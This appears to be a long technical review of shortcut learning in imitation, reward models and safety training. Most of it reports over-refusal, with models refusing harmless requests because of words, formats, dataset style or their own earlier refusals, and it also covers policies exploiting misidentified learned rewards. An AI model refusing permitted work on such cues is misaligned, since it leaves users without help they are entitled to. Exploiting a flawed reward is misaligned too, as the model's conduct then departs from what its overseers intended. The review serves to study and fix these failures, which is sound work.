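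Removing one cue may also just lead the model to rely on another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone controller copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld that command, it relied on the measured velocity instead. A refusal model that can no longer use the attack team's format as a cue could similarly switch to the team's vocabulary.

The copycat problem isn't inevitable. Newer training methods may produce policies that rely too little on past actions as well as too much, so *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) compares how predictable a robot's actions are from its past actions with how predictable the expert's are. Its remedy is to make the policy predict its past actions as well, instead of hiding them from it. This preserves a connection between past and future actions that training would otherwise lose.

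### Asking the expert where the rules disagree

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy doesn't require the trainer to know which cue is wrong. It works as follows:

1. Describe each situation by a list of separate factors. In the Atari games, another network compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers.

2. Train one policy on random subsets of the factors. A random mask hides some of them at each training step, and the policy also receives the mask, so it learns how to act on any subset. Each subset $G$ is a hypothesis about what caused the expert's actions.

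3. Let a mixture of these policies act, and record the situations it reaches. For each situation $x$, compute how much the policies differ from their mixture:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_G(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(x)\big)\big]$$

4. Ask the expert what to do where $D(x)$ is largest, and score the subsets by how well they predict the answers. If no expert is available, run the policy with different subsets and score each one by its total reward.

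5. Use these scores to estimate a weight for each factor, then keep the subset that the weights favour.

In the driving example, when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off, a policy that uses only the light would keep driving, while one that responds to the pedestrian would brake. A single answer from the expert in this situation is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis that the light is the cause. Such frames are rare in the recordings, so the situations have to come from the learner's own attempts.

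On the hill and hopping tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the true causes. Expert queries also helped, and far fewer were needed than with DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the situations a learner visits. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on the hill task and tens of thousands on the hopping task to reach similar rewards.

The method has serious limits. Thirty factors have more than a billion subsets, and the method avoids trying them all by estimating one weight per factor, so it could miss a factor that matters only in combination with another. The factors must also be properly separated. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of the hill task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Expert queries didn't work at all in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide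 to scoring points. The researchers also planted the misleading cue themselves in every test.

A developer can still apply the idea to refusals. One way is to train several reward models, each with a different suspected shortcut removed, for example by rewriting requests in a common format or replacing violent words. The developer then scores a large pool of unlabelled requests and sends labellers the ones whose scores differ most between models. In the invented refusal dataset, the harm rule and the format rule give different results for a harmful request in an ordinary user's format. The pool needs to come from new sources, since the original two contain no such request. This search won't reveal an unsuspected shortcut that all the models rely on, because their scores will be similar.

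### Rewards learned from comparisons

Reward models can make the same mistake. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this using simulated robot tasks where the true reward was known. They used a program to compare pairs of attempts by their true reward, and trained a small network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward.

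| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target with a jointed arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones, so the problem was not that reinforcement learning had failed to find the best behaviour. In the target task, the policy folded the arm and spun it. Faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training comparisons, and spinning moved the joints far faster than in any of those comparisons. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement towards the back of the head rather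 than closeness to the mouth, and the policy pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions, starting with distractors, which are inputs that play no part in the true reward. The more of these they removed in the target task, the better the policy did. Removing them didn't help with feeding, because the reward model had misused the distance between spoon and mouth, which does affect the true reward. Removing every irrelevant input therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use the relevant ones correctly.

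Label noise made the policy worse without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. One simulated labeller sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made about 3% of the labels wrong in one set of runs. The reward model trained on these choices did at least as well on test comparisons as one trained on perfect labels, but the policy trained with it performed far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

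Hiding relevant information from the reward model hurt performance the most. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the policy didn't need the missing information to do the task, but the reward model needed it to learn what the comparisons rewarded. Hidden context in chat feedback could similarly lead a reward model to give too much weight to whatever it can observe.

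Two natural fixes failed. Penalizing the policy for leaving the range of situations in the comparisons made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Success also stayed low after 50 rounds of new comparisons that included the latest policy's attempts. This is surprising, since the spinning arm should lose such comparisons, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary. All these reward models were small networks without pretraining, so the results are better evidence of how the failure works than of how often it occurs in language models. In a simpler running task, where the reward depended mostly on one visible feature, more data did make the learned reward roughly match the true one.

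*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks for studying the problem in fixed datasets. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water becomes calm when it arrives. A reward model can learn to reward calm water, so the agent gets a high score for standing still anywhere.

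Their remedy also picks the recorded attempt whose rank would give the reward model the most information, has a person place it in a ranked list, and derives comparisons with everything already on the list. In a task with a barrier of lava, the average return rose from 8.70 to 17.65 and the standard deviation fell from 12.83 to 1.97. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fewer runs learning the wrong goal. They expect the method to be sensitive to labelling errors, and with five runs per task the statistical evidence is weak. The large spread under standard training means that someone who does a single run may get the right goal or the wrong one by luck.

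Experts can also indicate what caused their actions while they demonstrate. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games, and penalised the network for attending to other parts of the screen. Scores rose by an average of 13.0% over ordinary imitation, and by 27.1% when the screen showed the previous action. But much of the loss in score from showing the previous action remained. In Demon Attack, it cut the ordinary imitator's score from 734 to 263, and gaze training raised the score to only 437. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method isn't designed to prevent copying of earlier actions, since gaze identifies the relevant part of an image but not the relevant moment. For text, a labeller could highlight the words that decided a choice, which might help a reward model in a similar way.

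### Earlier refusals in a conversation

The brake-light loop requires an action that changes the model's next input. A single request to a chatbot has no such loop, because the user writes it before the model does anything. The chatbot's shortcuts are more like an example in *CIVIL* (2025), in which a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by the bowl, but its actions didn't create that correlation. A chat policy can't raise its score by changing the request's format, as the robot arm could by spinning faster, but it can change its own reply. It could therefore exploit a reward model that overrates apologetic wording, much as a policy could exploit Tien and colleagues' rewards.

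In a long conversation, the loop can return because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. Both of Wen and colleagues' conditions could easily hold. Refusals may come in runs, since a user who wants something harmful can reword the request several times, and the input contains the earlier refusals word for word. A model trained on such conversations could learn to refuse because it has just refused.

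This would make single-question tests misleading. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5% of harmless questions when its last reply was an answer, and 50% when its last reply was a refusal. In a long harmless conversation, it will refuse about 9% of the time. If the rate after a refusal is 90% instead of 50%, it will refuse about a third of the time. A test that asks each question in a new conversation will show a 5% refusal rate in both cases.

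No published study seems to have trained a chat model on conversations with runs of refusals and then tested whether it uses its own refusals as the cue to refuse again. The evidence from finished models is indirect and mixed. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave nine commercial models a request they usually refused, then a milder one on an unrelated topic. Compliance with the milder request was lower than when it was asked alone for five models, higher for two and nearly unchanged for two. It fell from 30.8% to 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but rose from 27.2% to 44.0% for Claude Opus 5.

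These questions asked for critical opinions about types of institution, and the model also complied with them less often after answering a harmless question. On borderline requests from public benchmarks, an earlier harmless exchange didn't reduce compliance. An earlier refusal still lowered it by roughly 5 to 28 percentage points on all five models that had at least 20 test requests, though each model had only one try per request.

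Even the benchmark result doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal, because the conversation also contained the request that led to it. If a user has just asked how to poison a neighbour, a cautious answer to a question about poisonous houseplants is reasonable. A cleaner experiment would keep the earlier request and change only the model's reply to it. Jordan cites a 2023 study that comes closer to this. In that study, adding invented refusals to the prompt made attacks succeed less often.

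In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and varied only how many of the models' earlier answers were wrong. The more of these answers were wrong, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering. A model's earlier replies can therefore affect its later ones even when nothing else changes, although models that tend to repeat errors may not also tend to repeat refusals.

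Language-model agents can also do worse with more information. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their full history with agents that kept only the last six rounds. Over eight tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with the short one. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 64.6 with the full history and 66.0 with the short one. The researchers attribute the worse results to imitation of earlier replies, because the attention of the open models they examined to those replies increased as the conversation grew. Attention is only suggestive evidence, and long inputs also cause other difficulties.

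Clearing most of the history at intervals raised Qwen's score to 68.9. Wan and colleagues then used DPO to train models toward the action they would output with a short history and away from the one they would output with a long history. Combined with the clearing, this training raised Qwen's score to 72.5 but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested models on 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, with up to four earlier replies in the input. For three of the models, the rate of full refusals stayed about the same or fell slightly. A general trend toward refusal is therefore unlikely in these models, but the averages don't separate turns that followed a refusal from the rest.

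Developers can check for this problem by adapting Wen and colleagues' predictability measure. They count how often one refusal follows another in the training conversations, then replay the same user messages to the trained model, leaving its own replies in its input, and count again. If refusals follow refusals much more often in the replay, the model may be copying itself. Developers can then swap some of the earlier refusals for harmless answers, keeping the user's messages unchanged, to test whether the refusals themselves are the cue.

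## Refusals: which cues models learn from harmful and harmless requests

Early safety training produced assistants that refused or deflected far too often. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many policies trained during the research gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. Some advised users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Anthropic's researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a request written to provoke harm, and a policy only has to recognise harmful requests to use it. Helpfulness is harder to learn because a good answer is different for every request. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

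Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) repeated the comparison with 54 small reward models trained on HH-RLHF. In one test, the models compared a refusal with an answer, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that look harmful. Models trained only on harmlessness labels correctly preferred the refusal for 98.7% of the harmful requests, but preferred the answer for only 5.8% of the harmless ones. They had learned to favour refusals almost regardless of the request. Models trained only on helpfulness labels mostly favoured answers, and were right on 11.5% of the harmful requests and 91.4% of the harmless ones. Models trained on both kinds of label were right on 86.1% and 63.9%, so their preferences did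 depend on the request, but they still favoured refusing 36% of the harmless ones. Larger reward models probably do better, since Anthropic's researchers found that they judged both qualities more accurately.

Current assistants refuse far fewer harmless requests in the standard tests, which Jordan describes as close to saturated for recent commercial models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. But assistants can still refuse many harmless requests in specialised subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the prompts in the harmless tier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Judging by the totals, both refused every prompt in the other tiers. The harmless tier has only 12 prompts, each tried five times, but Opus 4.7's refusals hardly depended on the tier, as if biology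 itself were the cue.

However, some refusals don't come from the model. Developers often put a separate classifier in front of it, which blocks requests before the model writes anything. When Jordan screened Claude Opus 5 with 7,664 prompts, the classifier stopped 794 of them, including 517 that their sources had labelled harmless, and the model itself refused 790. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about rare diseases, and all of these refusals were blocks before generation. The three other models in the comparison refused none. Anthropic has since reduced such errors but said of Fable 5.1 that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses out of caution. Counting these blocks as the model's own refusals will give a misleading picture of the rule the model learned. Experiments with small open models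 avoid this problem, and the researchers know exactly which examples they trained the models on.

### The harmless remainder of a harmful request

A request for help making a fake testimonial video has a harmful element, the intent to deceive customers, and harmless ones: making a video, endorsing a product, and perhaps the opening "Can you help me". A model trained to refuse this request could learn to associate any of these elements with refusing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the harmless ones "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

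To isolate them, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and then rewrite the request, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally and securely. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it, and otherwise tried again.

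They then trained a version of Llama 3 that seldom refuses anything, using SFT on the original harmful requests with refusals as the replies. The error they minimised was

$$\alpha L_{\text{refusals}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{harmless}}$$

where $L_{\text{harmless}}$ is the error on harmless requests with ordinary answers. With $\alpha = 1$ the model learns from refusals alone, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ the harmless examples carry most of the weight.

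The researchers also tested three rewordings of each harmless remainder. The first keeps all the people, things and actions but uses different words. The second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number, so the filing cabinet disappears and the request is just about obtaining documents safely from an office. These are the shares the model refused:

| Test request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and harmless examples |
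|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless remainder | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The 100% figure is weaker evidence for refusal triggers than it looks, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its data perfectly by refusing everything. This model did refuse nearly all of even the loosest rewordings. The last column is more informative because its training data included answers. There, new wording made almost no difference, but dropping parts of the content lowered the refusal rate by up to 26 points. So the model must have been responding to content that the harmless remainder shares with the harmful request, and not only to exact phrases. The loosest rewordings are also vaguer, which may account for some of the drop.

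Lu, Xu and colleagues explain why refusals spread in this way in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). If a training step raises the probability of refusing request $x$, the change for another request $x'$ is roughly proportional to a similarity $K(x', x)$, which measures how far the outputs for the two requests depend on the same weights in the same way. They mixed 1,000 harmful requests with refusals into 20,000 ordinary examples and measured this similarity throughout training. The similarity between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes was high and hardly changed, so training a model to refuse harmful requests also made it more likely to refuse the lookalikes. Two of the three models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful requests, but all three also refused more than 20% of the lookalikes. The smallest model's probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form rose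 to about 10% early in training.

### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

If harmless content becomes associated with refusals because it occurs only in refused requests, the obvious remedy is to include the same content in requests that the model answers. Xue and colleagues used the harmless remainders themselves for this. They compared 248 of these, each with a helpful answer, against about 22,000 generic examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. The results for the Llama 3 model, in per cent, were:

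| Test | Before training | With generic examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| General conversation | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| School mathematics | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Harmless versions of harmful tasks | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| Difficult lookalikes | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| *Harmful requests answered* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
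| JailbreakBench | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 |

Training on the matched examples gave far better results on every harmless test, with about a ninetieth as much harmless data. But it also raised unsafe compliance on SORRY-Bench from 1.36% to 7.95%. With reinforcement learning instead of SFT, the increase was larger, from 8.22% to 25.33%. After SFT, this model still refused more than half of the lookalikes, and its refusals remained above the level before training on all five tests. This contradicts Xue and colleagues' claim that their method brought refusals below that level.

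After training with generic examples, the model refused 95.75% of mathematics questions. Similarity to the harmful requests can't easily explain this, because the two have so little in common. One possible explanation is that the Alpaca requests and the harmful requests came from different sources, so the model could fit both by answering whatever looks like an Alpaca instruction and refusing everything else, including mathematics problems. The matched examples prevent this because they have the same subjects and phrasing as the harmful requests, which leaves the harm itself as one of the few differences. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the effect varies between models. A Qwen model trained with the generic examples refused only 30.4% of the mathematics questions.

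The harmless training examples have to match the harmful requests closely. When Xue and colleagues built them from the looser rewordings, refusals in general conversation rose from 21.11% to 54.56% when the rewordings lacked one element, and to 60.34% when they could lack any number, which is no better than with generic examples. Unsafe compliance on SORRY-Bench fell to around 4% in both cases, so here too the model became safer mostly by refusing more requests of all kinds.

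All these rates come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The method counts an apology followed by a full answer as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words as compliance. It also counts a useless reply to a harmful request as unsafe if it contains none of the phrases. These errors probably matter little for a change from 95.75% to 0.99%, but the smaller differences on the harmful tests could partly reflect changes in how the models phrase refusals.

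### The refusal phrase and the reason

Training examples for safety usually start with a stock refusal, followed by an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part causes false refusals. They took 256 harmful requests with safe replies and used a language model to rewrite the replies in several versions, changing as little else as possible. For each version, they trained four base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on the 256 safety examples plus 1,024 ordinary ones. They used another model, which they checked against human judgments, to classify whether each test reply complied.

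For Llama 3.1 8B the results were as follows. Each cell gives the shares of requests answered in two different test sets:

| Safety replies used in training | Harmless lookalikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reason | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Refusal phrase only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |
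| Reason only, in general terms | 66%, 60% | 3%, 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44%, 46% | 2%, 4% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reason | 55%, 55% | 2%, 2% |

Removing the refusal phrase nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that the model answered in the first test set. Moving the phrase from the beginning to the end of the reply, without changing the reason, raised that share from 39% to 60%. The model became slightly less safe, as its compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with compliance rising from 0% to 6%. On four tests with more deceptive harmful requests, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained with the phrase.

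The thank-you phrase is friendly and has nothing to do with refusing, yet it caused nearly as many false refusals as the stock refusal did. In both versions, every safety example began with the same words. A likely explanation is that a fixed opening gives all 256 requests the same first words to predict, so the model can learn to produce them from anything the requests share, including a violent word. A reason that mentions counterfeiting is harder to predict without using the request's topic. This would also explain why varying the refusal phrase helped, and why reasons that named the requested action did best.

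Kim and Kim looked for the cues by removing parts of each harmless request and checking which removal affected the model most. In one test set, they judged that the model trained with the phrase was most influenced by an isolated risky word in 61% of cases and by a meaningless part in another 30%. The model trained on reasons alone was most influenced by a meaningful part in 99% of cases.

They also tried to create a shortcut deliberately by adding the refusal phrase only to replies whose requests contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. The other replies gave only reasons. They trained separate models for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", then tested each on 50 harmless requests per word. Compliance fell most clearly for "shoot", from 88% to 72%, and for "steal", from 64% to 52%. For "kill", it fell by only three requests out of 50. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%,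 but putting the phrase on any of the other four words also lowered compliance on money requests, to 42%, so most of that drop wasn't specific to the word. The experiment supports the idea that a refusal phrase ties refusals to individual words, though the effect is modest for some of them.

Classifiers that judge replies can also learn a shortcut from refusal phrases, because almost every refusal in their training data is labeled "harmless" (*When Refusal Looks Safe*, 2026).

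### Words and formats in reasoning models

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found severe over-refusal after safety training in models that write out their reasoning before replying. One might expect such models to depend less on single words, because they have more opportunity to consider what the user wants. Averaged over three test sets, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrongly refused 1.67% of harmless requests before the training, 48.67% after SFT and 74.33% after reinforcement learning. For a 14-billion-parameter version, the rate was 3% before the training, 45% after SFT and 42.33% after reinforcement learning.

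Liu and colleagues tracked two shortcuts during reinforcement learning, sensitive vocabulary and the chat format (the fixed markers that software puts around each message). To measure dependence on the format, they compared how often the model replied safely to harmful requests with and without the markers. In the first 40 training steps, the reward rose quickly and the difference between the two rates grew. From step 40 to step 100, the difference shrank while false refusals kept increasing, which they interpret as a shift from relying on format to relying on vocabulary.

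After that, learning nearly stopped. The training method samples several replies to each request and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Once nearly all the replies earn the full reward, their rewards barely differ and training changes the model little. If the training requests are mostly harmful, a model that refuses because of a particular word earns the same reward as one that refuses because of the request's meaning.

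The curves alone don't prove that the model moved from one cue to the other, but the researchers also tested a separate remedy for each. For vocabulary, they identified the words in harmful requests that most affected the refusal, had GPT-4o write harmless requests with the same words, and trained the model to answer them helpfully. For the format, they trained the model to give the same safe reply when it couldn't attend to the markers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning:

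| Training | False refusals | Drop in safe replies without the markers |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 1.67% | 1.2 points |
| Standard | 74.33% | 6.5 points |
| Vocabulary remedy only | 28.67% | 12.9 points |
| Format remedy only | 70.00% | 2.6 points |
| Both | 31.00% | 3.6 points |

Each remedy reduced the shortcut it targeted but did little to reduce the other, so vocabulary appears to cause most of the false refusals. The vocabulary remedy alone nearly doubled the model's dependence on the format, a substitution like the one in the drone controller. With both remedies, safe replies to harmful requests in the normal format fell slightly, from 99.9% to 97.1%.

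Adding harmless requests reduced false refusals more than choosing their words carefully did. In a comparison using SFT, harmless requests built around the most influential words from harmful requests lowered false refusals from 48.67% to 28%, while those built around randomly chosen words from the same harmful requests lowered them to 35.33%. This agrees with Xue and colleagues' finding that harmless examples help when they share content with the harmful ones. However, safe replies to harmful requests fell by 10 points with random words, compared with 4 points with the most influential words.

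### When a model represents a request as harmless and still refuses

A model might refuse a harmless request because it mistakes the request for a harmful one. It might also correctly represent the request as harmless and refuse anyway. Researchers can distinguish these cases only in a limited sense, by checking whether the model's internal activations for that request resemble its activations for other requests.

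Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole input, after the format's closing markers, where the model is about to reply. At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests the model handled wrongly. Activations for wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless average at the end of the request, but closer to the harmful average at the end of the input. The activations therefore represented these requests as harmless before the model reached the point of refusing.

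The second result could also mean that the model changed its assessment of harm between the two points. To test this, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. They then shifted the model's activations towards either harm (the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the first point) or refusal (the difference between refused and answered requests at the second point). Shifting towards harm changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting towards refusal generally left it at "No", although the same shift makes a model refuse ordinary requests. This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harm direction varies between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction is more uniform.

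*HARC* (2026) found that the angle between the two directions changes from layer to layer. The angle was largest in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper found a similar structure in five model families.

These results also weaken one piece of evidence for refusal triggers. Xue and colleagues compared a model's activations for harmless requests with its activations for the harmless remainders, and found that requests the model refused were more similar to the remainders than requests it answered were. But they took the activations from the final position and used a model trained on refusals alone, which refused nearly all of the remainders. If activations at that position mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, any two refused requests will have similar activations, whatever they are about. The rewording tests are better evidence because they changed the content of the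 requests.

Wrong refusals may not all have the same internal cause. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas or judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". In the middle layers, wrongly refused requests were grouped with answered requests for the same task rather than with refused harmful ones. The shift from answering to wrongly refusing also went in a different direction for each task. On average, its cosine similarity with the direction for harmful requests was 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. These findings fit with Zhao and colleagues' results if a wrongly refused request stays near others for the same task and moves only a short way towards refusal. They also suggest that training a model to stop wrongly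 refusing translation requests may do little to reduce wrong refusals in sentiment analysis.

Models can also differ in what their refusals depend on. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the model's activations from one request to its partner, using a small set of directions that represent moral content. In OLMo 3, copying more of these directions kept increasing the effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusals stopped growing at about the level of a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what determined the refusals lay outside the moral directions. The experiment doesn't identify this part, which could include legitimate considerations as well as words and formats.

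Unlike OLMo's refusals, Llama 3.1 8B's depended on broader moral content. The result for a Qwen model was unclear because there were so few pairs. In GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, refusals depended on harm, but the model's written reasoning could change the decision either way. Reblitz-Richardson also compared OLMo checkpoints from different stages of training. The moral directions had formed by the end of pretraining, and later training only rotated them. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor before safety training (a cosine similarity of 0.155).

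So, as with the grammatical features in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, a model can have a usable representation of harm and still learn to refuse based on other cues. Teaching such a model more about what is harmful may do little to reduce its false refusals.

To start finding out why a model wrongly refused a request, a trainer can ask it in a separate conversation whether the request could cause harm. If the model says yes, its idea of harm may need correcting. If it says no, the more promising fix is to add training requests that share the same words, format or task but that the model should answer. This check takes only a minute, but it isn't conclusive because asking the question may change how the model treats the request.

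## When the model uses the style of a training dataset as its cue

Developers assemble an assistant's training data from many datasets. One teaches the model to write code, another to solve maths problems and another to refuse harmful requests. They often come from different teams or suppliers, and each has its own format and vocabulary. The style of a dataset is therefore correlated with the behaviour it teaches, as the attack team's format was correlated with harm in the invented refusal data. A model can learn to respond to the style, and it will then show the behaviour whenever an unrelated request shares that style.

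*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports many such cases in commercial models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The researchers asked it about 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It denied the sum every time when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The model can evidently add, so something in the wording makes it contradict the user, but the researchers found no clear pattern in which wordings do this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write some ordinary PHP code, apparently because the function names included "voucher" and "invoice".

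### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Failures like these are hard to find by guessing, so Murray and colleagues wrote a search program called SURF. It works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a rubric for one behaviour and when it is out of place, such as contradicting a user who is right.

2. The program starts with a large pool of short descriptions of requests, such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers had a language model extract these from the training data of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

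3. It draws up to five descriptions at random, and a language model writes a request that fits all of them. It does this about 360 times per round and sends the requests to the model under test.

4. Another language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. A score above 70 marks a clear failure.

5. The program keeps the highest-scoring requests so far and gives each description $a$ the weight

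$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of kept request $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of descriptions behind it. The next round draws descriptions in proportion to these weights. The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds.

Each search settles on one kind of failure, so the researchers typically ran 15 in parallel. The program only needs to send requests and read replies, which means it also works on models whose weights and training data are secret. For each model and behaviour, the researchers took 75 of the requests it found. These are the percentages that broke the rubric:

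| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a user who is right | Ignoring distress to focus on the task | Needless code | Needless maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
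| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

The table's figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because at the usual settings the program tries between 27,000 and 81,000 requests and keeps the worst. It can fill its list with failures even if they are rare. A low figure, such as Opus 4.5's 1% for refusals, could mean that the model seldom refuses harmless requests or that the search missed the ones it does refuse. Tülu 3's figures may be high partly because the descriptions came from its own training data. All the commercial models in the table have since been superseded, and the table doesn't show whether their successors have the same faults.

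The failures were not limited to one phrasing of each request. The researchers took the top 45 requests from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 replies to every version. Except for needless maths, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Adding the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a long set of instructions that comes before the user's message, made failures much rarer. This may be partly because the input no longer looked like the short, bare requests in the training data.

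### Tracing a failure to its dataset

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, whose data are public. Their second program, TURF, starts from a failed reply and works backwards:

1. In advance, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training request and ten of every training reply. The program turns these into embeddings and sorts the request descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.

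2. A language model describes the failed reply in ten ways without access to the rubric. A second one, which has the rubric, picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure. When a single model did both jobs, it tended to produce useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".

3. For each of the three, the program finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training replies. It then counts how often each cluster of request descriptions occurs among the requests that led to those replies.

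4. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failed request whose cluster has the highest count.

In one case, the model was asked to explain the sorting method mergesort in ten words or less, without code, and gave a long reply full of code. Of the 1,000 matches, 847 came from requests that mentioned a programming concept and only 3 from requests in Korean. The model had apparently learned to respond with code whenever a request mentioned a programming concept, regardless of the other instructions.

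The count doesn't adjust for how common a feature is in the data as a whole, so a feature that most requests share could rank first without causing anything. The result is best treated as a suggestion for an experiment, though some of the suggestions are easy to believe. For example, Tülu 3 tends to write code in response to formal language, and the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, with 85% of those occurrences in a single coding dataset.

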